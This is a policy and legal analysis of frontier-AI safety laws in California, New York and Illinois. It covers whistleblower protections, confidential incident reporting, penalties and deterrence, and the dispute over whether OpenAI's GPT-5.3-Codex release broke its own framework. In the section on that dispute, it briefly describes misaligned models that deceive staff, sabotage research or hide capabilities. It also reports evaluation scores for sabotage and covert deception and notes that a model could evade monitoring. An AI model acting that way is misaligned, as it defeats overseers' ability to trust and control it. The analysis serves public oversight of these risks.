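Employees can reveal what official filings leave out, such as a skipped test or a manager who overruled a safety team. Tech Policy Press's *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, published before SB 53 became law, argued that accountability requires that insiders can speak without fear of retribution. The state laws protect whistleblowers to different degrees.

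California and Illinois limit their special protections to "covered employees", whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who runs dangerous-capability tests would qualify, but a salesperson who overhears that the company skipped those tests would not. On a plain reading, an independent contractor who helped run the tests would not qualify either. Covered employees are also likely to work in small teams, so a company might easily guess who made a report.

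The protection covers reports of catastrophic danger as well as reports of violations, so a covered employee can report a weak framework even if the company is following it in full. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, but doesn't have to be right.

Legal protection also depends on whom the employee tells. California's law covers reports to two outside recipients, federal authorities and the state attorney general. Inside the company, it covers reports to the employee's superiors and to any covered colleague who has the power to look into the problem or fix it. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. Neither list includes journalists, and California's omits the Office of Emergency Services, although the state's general whistleblower law may protect some reports to that office.

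An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must run. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. None of this goes to the state automatically, but it creates a record that senior people knew about a concern, which could matter a great deal if the attorney general later investigates.

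California gives employees who suffer retaliation a strong position in court. The employee must first show that protected activity was more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A company that fired a safety researcher a week after they complained would need good records showing another reason.

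A court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and when deciding whether to, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend that relief. The civil-penalty clause in SB 53 doesn't list retaliation, so employees generally have to bring their own cases. The whistleblower section sets no fixed compensation and offers no reward for useful information.

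The Bloomberg Government opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that people will stay silent under California's law because few can afford to lose their livelihoods. This is persuasive, since a favourable burden of proof helps only after someone has lost a job and found a lawyer. The article also recommends giving whistleblowers a way to recover their losses, and it calls the California law the "high-water mark" of state protection.

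Illinois has amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation of the state's AI law in good faith, which makes it harder to accept the claim that California's whistleblower protections are the strongest. The Act already protected employees who tell a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois therefore protects more people, while California's AI law has more detailed rules on proof and court orders. Illinois's AI law has no whistleblower clause on burden of proof or remedies, so an employee would probably have to rely on the general Act.

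An early draft of New York's RAISE Act prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation per employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. The amended Act omits that ban, so AI workers in New York have to rely on the state's general employment law.

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, nonetheless asked those workers for tips (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). The RAISE Act was still more than three months from taking effect, so a tip that a developer had broken its safety framework could not yet support a case under the Act. According to Mondaq, James cited other laws, including New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,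 which allows civil claims over hacking. Tips could also help her office decide where to look once the RAISE Act applies.

### Outsiders and subpoenas

Members of the public can report incidents too. The state's Cybersecurity Integration Center runs California's portal, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites developers and the public to submit reports confidentially. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page also directs people there. Agencies in all three states must review developers' incident reports but only "may" review the public's.

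These portals are for critical safety incidents, and members of the public will rarely know enough to explain why an event qualifies. Victims are an exception. If an AI agent breaks into a company's website, the company may find traces on its own servers before the developer reports anything. Legal 500 reports that a few states have filed or are considering cases over such intrusions, generally under consumer protection law.

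Watchdog groups are better placed to compare a company's framework with the transparency report for a new model. They can complain to the attorney general if the two don't match, as one group did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Their main weakness is that they see only what the company has published. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which assessed companies before SB 53 took effect, found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at OpenAI. OpenAI may have had no such framework, or it may have had one and kept it private.

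The same assessment describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers unauthorized access to frontier models, apparently even if no one is injured. Developers might therefore warn one another about stolen weights even when they have no duty to tell the state. How they use the agreement is unclear.

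An attorney general who has grounds for suspicion can use an investigative subpoena to require a company to hand over documents or answer questions. The penalty clauses in the three AI laws don't mention subpoenas, so prosecutors rely on their general powers, which have already come up in California's dispute with OpenAI. A subpoena can obtain the test records, messages and internal complaints that the other channels miss. It works best when investigators know what to ask for, so a whistleblower's tip can be very valuable.

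It also works only if the records exist. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, which lets investigators check whether a redaction hid a problem, but it has no similar rule for the underlying test logs. A company could lawfully delete some of those logs under an ordinary retention policy before anyone suspected a breach, unless its framework or another law required it to keep them.

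### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

All three states' laws are meant to exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California also exempts reports from covered employees. Its legislature justified the secrecy by saying that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is reasonable for a report that explains how a model evaded monitoring, since publishing it could help someone reproduce the evasion. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid.

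New York's and Illinois's exemptions from public disclosure are carelessly drafted. New York's exemption for internal-use reports refers to section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employee reports made "under Section 30", but its whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Courts would probably read both provisions as the legislatures intended, but a journalist denied access could challenge the exemptions.

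Secrecy makes the agencies' work hard to check. It also means that other developers could miss a warning that applied to their own models, and researchers could not tell whether one company had more incidents than its rivals.

California, New York and Illinois each require yearly reports of anonymized, combined information. California's requirement begins on 1 January 2027 and New York's on 1 January 2028, while Illinois must produce its first report by 1 January 2029. In California, the Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents and the attorney general will report on disclosures by covered employees, both to the legislature and the governor. The New York and Illinois reports must also include any recommended changes to the law and other information relevant to frontier model safety, so their agencies can explain more of what they have learned.

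California's reports don't have to cover the quarterly summaries, so they may never show how many developers sent summaries or how many were late. The portal's page gives no count of filings. The first incident report should show how many reports the office has reviewed, but a low number could mean that models were behaving safely, that the definition was too narrow to catch what went wrong, or that developers had failed to report incidents.

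## What must be proved when a developer is accused of breaking its own framework?

SB 53 penalises large developers for four kinds of breach, and the attorney general needs different evidence for each. The penalty clause does not mention intent, carelessness or harm, so a developer can be liable for an honest mistake that hurt nobody, unless an exemption applies. The clause also sets no special standard of proof, so the ordinary civil standard would presumably apply, and the state would have to show that a breach more likely than not occurred.

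| Breach | What California must show | Differences in New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or deficient document | The developer had to publish or send a document and either didn't, or left out required content | New York requires more detail in the framework; Illinois adds audit documents from 2028 |
| Unreported incident | An event met one of the four statutory definitions, the developer discovered it, and no report followed within 15 days | The limit is 72 hours, and facts supporting a reasonable belief can start the clock |
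| False or misleading statement | A statement about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework, was false or misleading in a way that mattered | Same ban and same exemption for good faith |
| Failure to follow the framework | The framework required something in the circumstances, and the developer didn't do it | Same test, but Illinois's framework duty starts in 2028 |

The penalty clause leaves out some duties. For example, a developer that skipped its annual framework review would commit none of these breaches, unless it had promised the review in the framework itself.

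### Documents and statements

It is easy to prove that a document is missing but much harder to prove that it is deficient, because SB 53 requires a developer only to describe how it "approaches" each required topic. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in September 2025 that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only made developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could comply by admitting that it hardly uses outside testers. The attorney general would have a stronger case if the framework omitted a required topic, or if the company materially changed the framework without publishing a justification.

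A framework could also fall short by setting its threshold for harm too high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Catastrophic risk under SB 53 starts at just over 50 people or $1 billion in property damage. If a developer published only a framework with a threshold like OpenAI's, the attorney general could argue that the framework ignored the smaller catastrophes the law covers. OpenAI could point to a footnote in its framework stating that its safety measures also address many less severe harms.

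Even if the ban covers a statement's subject, the state must show that the statement was materially false or misleading. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", but courts applying similar laws usually ask whether the error would have mattered to a reasonable audience.

The good-faith exemption covers a statement only if the speaker made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose an executive relies on a manager's mistaken email and tells a journalist that an outside laboratory tested a new model. The exemption probably protects the company if she had no reason to doubt the email, but probably doesn't if she had also received a message saying that the laboratory had cancelled the test, even if she forgot about it. SB 53 doesn't specify who must prove good faith, though courts often place that burden on the party relying on an exemption.

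The July 2025 version of the bill had no such exemption. The committee's September analysis lists the exemption among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

The good-faith exemption covers only statements. If a company honestly misreads its framework and fails to follow it, good faith is no defence. Good faith might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

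### Failure to follow a framework

To show that a developer broke its framework, the attorney general must prove that the framework in force at the time contained a commitment, that the facts triggered it, and that the developer failed to carry it out. All three points came into dispute within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out other computer tasks, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, treats the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so for a launch. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws.

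OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity as a precaution, saying that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

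The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said that the High rating required special safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A model is misaligned when it acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

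OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The table compares the framework with the system card on the points in dispute.

| Point in dispute | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
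|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment | At High cyber capability, "for large-scale internal deployment" | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Where autonomy comes in | In the description of the risk, in the column next to the safeguards | In a note that calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and gives OpenAI's "intended meaning" |
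| How OpenAI measures autonomy | A definition, but no test or threshold | No robust test; OpenAI used substitutes such as TerminalBench |
| What protection OpenAI needs or has for internal use | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, set out in a Safeguards Report | Monitoring that OpenAI considered inadequate for such a report |

The commitment concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, although much of the debate was about the model's release to customers. The attorney general would have to prove that internal use was large-scale, a term the framework doesn't define. Some evidence is public. OpenAI's monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through its standard software, and the company said its engineers had used early versions of the model to debug its training. The attorney general would need company records to show how many staff used the model and when they started.

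### The case against OpenAI

The wording favours the critics. In the safeguards column of the row for High cyber capability, OpenAI specified that protections against misuse apply to external deployment and protections against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment, but it included no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the next column, which explains why the capability is dangerous.

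Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to accept. In a separate table of capabilities still under research, the entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. If that entry applies only to autonomous models, it already covers the combination OpenAI described, and the cybersecurity row would add little on OpenAI's reading. If it applies to every High model, OpenAI owed a report whether or not GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous.

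At least one outside reader had reached a similar view before the dispute. In April 2025 the AI safety blog ailabwatch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Its summary said, with the qualifier "probably", that High cyber capability triggered them for large-scale internal deployment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said after the release that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

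The critics also had an argument that held even if OpenAI was right about the wording. OpenAI had no reliable way to measure long-range autonomy, so it could not be sure that the model lacked it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The blogger Zvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that a company that can't rule out a dangerous capability should act as though the model has it, a rule OpenAI had followed for cybersecurity.

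The system card contains evidence for this argument too. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave it 0.88 out of 1 on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model being incapable of causing harm, as OpenAI's did.

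### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's best argument comes from how the framework is supposed to work. When a model reaches a threshold, staff first identify the plausible ways the associated harm could happen in the planned deployment, then choose safeguards for each. The only misalignment danger in the cybersecurity row involves a model that combines hacking skill with long-range autonomy. If the model lacks that autonomy, the danger can't arise as the row describes, and the safeguard has nothing to prevent. The safeguards are also labeled "guidelines" in their column heading.

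Even on the critics' reading, the framework lets OpenAI argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm because it can't carry out tasks autonomously. This is one of several such claims the framework lists. OpenAI would still have to support the claim in a Safeguards Report, but it might be able to do so without adding any technical controls.

Some of the test results also supported the company. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security laboratory. It also failed three of the simulated attacks in OpenAI's own tests, including one that required working out and evading a network's detection rules. Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert deception, and its sabotage tests used short tasks in which the model was told to cause harm. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group,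 had confirmed the judgement on autonomy.

The critics have the better reading of the cybersecurity row in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI listed two conditions next to its safeguards there, and it can't easily claim that readers should have found a third condition in another column. Still, Zvi went too far in writing that he had seen no credible argument that OpenAI might not be in violation, because the framework does tie safeguards to specific risks.

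Even under a reading that favours the critics, the attorney general would need evidence of large-scale internal use and inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's comment about its monitoring helps show that the safeguards were inadequate, but it concerns only one of them. The company could argue that other measures, such as the model's training or limits on its access, were enough. Investigators would need the unpublished reports and the Safety Advisory Group's records to test that argument.

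It is also unclear how a court would treat wording that it found ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. That approach would hurt OpenAI, but it may not apply because a safety framework isn't a contract with the state. A company facing a penalty can also argue that it was entitled to fair notice of what the law required. This argument is weaker than usual because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time.

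The same facts would make a false-statement claim harder to win. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". That statement might turn out to be wrong if a court later found that OpenAI had broken its framework. Even then, OpenAI could defeat the false-statement claim under the good-faith exemption by showing that it honestly held a reasonable view of unclear wording.

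The attorney general's office took no public position on the allegation. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November 2026, and a later section covers that case.

### How self-written rules reward vagueness

OpenAI faced this complaint partly because its framework contained a commitment clear enough to check. If the cybersecurity row had required only "appropriate measures" during internal use, the Midas Project would have had little to compare with the system card. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plans.

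In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model with Critical capability, the level above High, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Investigators could check whether training continued. But OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's capabilities only if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". To prove a breach of this promise, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had made that judgement, that a suitable tester was available, and that testing was feasible.

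The central promise, to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks before deployment, is also hard to enforce. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The breach would be fairly clear if the company skipped that process, but if it followed the process and reached a poor conclusion, the attorney general would need experts to persuade a court that the company's own experts were wrong.

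Critics made similar points before SB 53 took effect. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework requires and which it merely allows or encourages, and concluded that it guarantees no risk mitigation practices. According to the ailabwatch post, the framework's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". These judgements are a little harsh, given the promise to halt development at the Critical level, but they describe most of the framework fairly.

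Enforcement could discourage candour as well as precision. Much of the best evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card, including the admissions about its monitoring and its lack of a reliable autonomy test. Zvi, who thought OpenAI had broken the law, complained that it was being punished under SB 53 for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A lawyer reviewing the next system card might well suggest removing such passages. The ban on misleading statements limits how much a company can leave out, but it doesn't require it to disclose every weakness.

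OpenAI's precautionary rating creates a similar problem. The company could have decided that the evidence for High capability was inconclusive and left the model unrated, and the disputed safeguards would then not have applied. If only cautious ratings bring legal risk, companies have a reason to be less cautious.

Vagueness can hurt companies too. A company can prove that it complied with a precise rule, but if the rule is unclear, outsiders can dispute what it meant, as OpenAI found. Customers and employees may also value firm promises. But the benefits of precision are uncertain, and a company's lawyers will usually give more weight to a possible penalty.

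### Ways to limit vagueness

Legislators can require frameworks to be more specific. In July 2025 the California bill still required developers to describe their testing procedures and other measures "in specific detail", according to the Assembly committee. Developers would also have had to state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and, if they released a model despite a catastrophic risk, publish their reasons. The final law requires much less. New York's stricter wording restores some of the lost precision and gives the attorney general a basis for treating a vague framework as deficient.

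The duty to justify changes addresses a different problem, a company quietly weakening a promise that has become inconvenient. It would have applied if OpenAI had amended the cybersecurity row. OpenAI instead said what it had meant all along and that it would make the meaning clearer in future versions. SB 53 required the company to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if that explanation was a material change, but required nothing if it was only a clarification. A company therefore has a reason to describe a new rule as an old one. Legislators could remove that incentive by requiring the same notice for any interpretation that narrows a safeguard.

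Requiring developers to disclose changes also doesn't address exceptions that a framework contains from the start. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit the exception, but a company that met them could weaken its safeguards and still comply with its framework.

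A regulator could write rules that make frameworks easier to check. New York's oversight office, for example, might use its power over reporting to make developers list each binding commitment, the event that triggers it and the records that would show compliance. Such a list would have been very useful in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Because this rule would only require disclosure, it probably falls within the office's powers.

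Minimum standards would go further. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that federal agencies should be able to start a formal process for setting standards and hold companies to the result. It suggests basing the standards on the best practices in companies' own commitments. ARI also praised the original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards in addition to its ban on unreasonably risky models.

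A minimum standard would give companies less reason to write vague frameworks, since they could no longer lower their duties by promising less. But it would change what the attorney general has to prove. Under the current laws, the main question is whether a company did what it said it would. Under a reasonableness standard, both sides would bring experts to argue about how dangerous the model was and which protections a careful developer would have used. These cases would be slower and less predictable, although courts regularly decide similar questions about drugs, cars and medical treatment.

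### The case for flexible frameworks

The argument against detailed standards is that nobody yet knows which ones would work. The Assembly committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which says that early rules based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities. Flexible frameworks let states impose some duty now without claiming to know which technical standards are right.

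OpenAI's cybersecurity tests show how quickly a detailed rule could become outdated. The company introduced its simulated network attacks in April 2025, replaced its set of hacking puzzles in July, and added new attack scenarios in August, November and February 2026. A statute that specified the April 2025 version would have required an obsolete test within a year. OpenAI also warned that a model could pass all three of its current tests and still not have High capability, so a law that treated the scores as conclusive could impose safeguards on models without that capability.

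This is a good reason to let companies and regulators revise tests, but a much weaker reason to leave unclear what a company must do with the results. A framework can name the person who decides, set a deadline, and state what happens when no reliable test exists, without locking in particular tests. OpenAI could have written that it would treat a model as autonomous until it had a sound way to show otherwise, or that it would rely on substitute tests in the meantime. Either sentence would have prevented much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the first would have been considerably safer.

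## Are the penalties large enough to deter?

The state penalties are probably large enough to make a developer publish a document or file a report, but on their own they are too small to make it delay a valuable release. California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, and a few weeks' lead over a rival may be worth hundreds of times that.

### What a breach costs

The penalty clause in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), caps penalties at $1 million per violation and ties the amount to severity. New York and Illinois have the same cap for a first violation but raise it to $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*). The EU caps fines at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap grows with the company once turnover exceeds €500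 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Later violations | Up to $1 million each | Up to $3 million each | Up to $3 million each | Same limit |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day | No such duty |
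| Who acts | Attorney general | Attorney general; DIGIT for the daily charge | Attorney general; emergency management agency for the daily charge | European Commission |
| Orders to stop a breach | Only in whistleblower cases | None in the penalty clause | None in the penalty clause | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Only the attorney general can sue for the main state penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and California gets the same result by reserving the penalty claim for the attorney general. Someone injured by a model would have to sue under other law.

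None of the three penalty clauses mentions an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The version New York's legislature originally passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as a fine. All three current laws leave other statutes' remedies intact, so an attorney general might still obtain an order under one of those statutes. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows injunctions and has its own penalties.

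The daily charge for a missing disclosure statement is the weakest of these penalties. A company that operated without one for a year would owe only $365,000, though the attorney general could also sue.

### When a breach pays

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a decision about costs and benefits. In its simplest form, his model predicts that a breach pays when

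G > p × F

G is what the company gains from the breach, p is the probability that it will have to pay a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty. The expected penalty is p times F. The company pays only if the state discovers the breach, decides to sue, and wins, so p is the probability that all three happen.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover has promised in its framework to install a safeguard before releasing a model. Skipping the safeguard would avoid a delay and gain the company $300 million. A single $1 million penalty, equal to about 26 minutes of turnover, can't deter this company, because it would come out $299 million ahead even if it were certain to pay.

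A fine at the EU's 3% cap would be $600 million. If the company sees a 50% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $300 million, the same as the gain, so the breach is profitable in expectation only if the chance is below 50%. The Commission could also fine the company less than the cap. A fine of 1% of turnover would be $200 million, which is less than the gain even if the fine were certain.

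In Becker's model, a government can make up for a small penalty by catching more offenders. Whistleblowers, audits and quarterly filings can all raise p, the probability of punishment, but if the gain from a breach is larger than the maximum penalty, even certain punishment won't make the breach unprofitable. A low maximum may also reduce p, because an attorney general with few lawyers has little reason to spend years fighting a rich company over $1 million. Illinois offsets this slightly by paying the penalties into a fund for the attorney general's office.

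The same formula gives a very different result for duties that are cheap to meet. Suppose a developer could save $200,000 in staff time by not publishing a transparency report. Anyone can see that the report is missing, so the chance of a penalty might be 90%. The expected penalty would then be as much as $900,000, so publishing would be cheaper.

This helps explain why lawyers disagree about whether the penalties are large. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a legal blog post, calls California's $1 million "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance and good records. An article in New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest", although New York's fines are higher for repeat violations. The first view is more plausible for paperwork requirements than for safeguards that delay a product's release, where the second is more plausible.

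A flat maximum also weighs most heavily on the smallest companies it covers. $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, but about 79 seconds of revenue for a technology group with $400 billion a year. The EU's maximum stays in proportion because it is a percentage of the whole company's turnover, not just that of its AI business.

A penalty can also be judged against the harm it is meant to prevent, instead of the company's gain. Economists who built on Becker's work often recommend setting the fine at the expected harm divided by the probability of paying it, so that a company bears the cost of the risks it imposes on others. If skipping the safeguard adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster, the expected harm is $50 million. With a 25% chance of a penalty, the fine would have to be $200 million. California's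 maximum is too small by this measure too, although any real estimate of the harm would be very uncertain.

An injunction would instead reduce the gain from the breach. If a court ordered the developer to withdraw the model until the safeguard was ready, the company would lose the early sales that made the breach worthwhile. The order would have to come quickly, though, because the company might make most of those sales before a full trial ended.

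### How many violations is one breach?

The worked example treats the missing safeguard as one violation. An attorney general could argue for many more, and the method of counting can affect the total penalty more than the amount per violation does. The table shows the maximum penalties for skipping the safeguard under different counting methods. The New York and Illinois figures assume $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each additional one.

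| What counts as a violation | California | New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each of four models released without the safeguard | $4 million | $10 million |
| Each of 90 days | $90 million | $268 million |
| Each of 365 days | $365 million | $1.09 billion |

If violations are counted per model, the penalty is still far below the $300 million gain. Counting them per day could raise it above the gain if the breach lasts long enough. For a year-long breach, the maximum penalties would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying them were above about 82% in California or 27% in New York or Illinois. A 90-day breach would still be profitable in all three states.

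None of the three statutes defines a "violation", but their wording suggests how to count violations of most duties. A developer is liable if it "fails to report an incident", so each unreported incident is probably a separate violation. The same reasoning applies to each false statement and each missing document. A company that made assessments every quarter but sent California no internal-use summaries for a year would probably have committed four violations.

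Violations are harder to count when a developer doesn't follow its framework. The clause refers to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which could mean one violation for the whole document, one for each broken promise, one for each affected model or one for each day. This is also the breach most likely to bring the developer a large gain, because the framework contains the promises that can delay a release.

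Developers in New York and Illinois have a good argument against counting each day of a violation separately. Both legislatures wrote "each day" into the charge for missing disclosure statements but not into the main penalty clause, and a court could conclude that the omission was deliberate. An attorney general could reply that the duty to comply with a framework is continuous, so each day of noncompliance is a new violation. That reply may be slightly stronger in California, because SB 53 has no daily charge to compare with and requires courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes.

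The New York and Illinois laws also leave the meaning of "subsequent" unclear. It could cover any violation after the first, including several in the same lawsuit, or only a violation committed after a court has penalised the company. The maximum penalty for 90 daily violations in a first case would be $268 million on the first reading and $90 million on the second.

Attorneys general can also seek penalties for several kinds of violation at once. Suppose the developer skips the safeguard, leaves required information about it out of the transparency report, and tells reporters that the safeguard is in place. Those are plausibly three violations, worth up to $3 million in California and $7 million in each of the other two states. If all three states sued after Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, the total could reach $17 million, less than 6% of the gain.

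Even a court that accepted daily counting wouldn't have to impose the maximum for every day, since each penalty depends on severity. Still, the uncertainty may deter some companies. If the developer in the example saw a one-in-ten chance that a New York court would count all 365 days at the maximum, its expected penalty if it lost would be about $110 million, much more than $1 million but well below what it gained.

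### Costs beyond the penalty

A developer that breaks the law may lose much more than the fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm alert, warns that companies also risk losing goodwill among people who use AI. If L stands for losses other than the fine, a breach is profitable when G > p × (F + L). With a $1 million penalty and a 50% chance of a finding against the company, L would have to exceed $599 million, or about 3% of yearly turnover, to deter the developer in the example.

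Losses on that scale are possible. A bank or hospital that has promised its regulators that it uses reliable suppliers can't easily ignore a court's finding that a supplier broke its own safety rules. Investors may see the finding as a sign of bad management and demand better terms. But customers are less likely to leave if the developer has the best model or they think its rivals are no safer.

Private lawsuits could cost a developer more than either the fine or the lost customers. The state AI laws don't let injured people sue under them, but they preserve claims under other laws. After a serious accident, victims could use a proven breach of the AI laws as evidence that the developer was careless, and shareholders could claim that its false safety statements misled them. Victims would still have to show that the breach contributed to their injuries, and the New York State Senate's text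 preserves the developer's right to blame someone else.

Private lawsuits deter less when a breach causes no visible harm. If a developer skips a safeguard and nothing goes wrong, nobody has an injury to sue over, and the public may never learn of the breach. If the state catches the developer, the developer may settle without admitting a violation, which leaves private plaintiffs without a proven breach to rely on.

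Developers can get bad publicity without a court ruling, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed, so a damaging news story may be much more likely than a penalty. But reporters need sources, and the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to the states are confidential.

Becker's model also simplifies how companies decide. The company pays the fine, but individual managers decide whether to wait for the safeguard. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date might take the risk even when the formula favours waiting. A general counsel might insist on compliance even when the formula favours a breach, because many companies treat obeying the law as a fixed requirement rather than a cost to weigh. This attitude is probably the best reason to think small penalties can still work, though it is least reliable when the framework is vague enough for a lawyer to approve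 what the managers want.

### Why New York lowered its figures

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. On 9 December, Governor Hochul sent back a rewrite based on California's law. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that the rewrite would have capped fines at $1 million. Hochul at first treated it as her best offer, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

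Hochul and the legislators settled on penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Hochul preferred a flat $1 million, so the higher figure looks like a concession to the legislators. The March 2026 amendments put these amounts into law.

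Hochul publicly defended the rewrite as a way to make state laws consistent, saying the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Industry lobbyists had also argued that matching state laws would give companies certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, ran an advertisement claiming that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation.

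Consistency is a good reason to use the same definitions and reporting forms, since differences there create extra work for every developer. It is a much weaker reason to use the same penalties, because a company that follows the law does the same work whether the maximum fine is $1 million or $10 million. Nor is consistency evidence that California's figure was the right one to copy.

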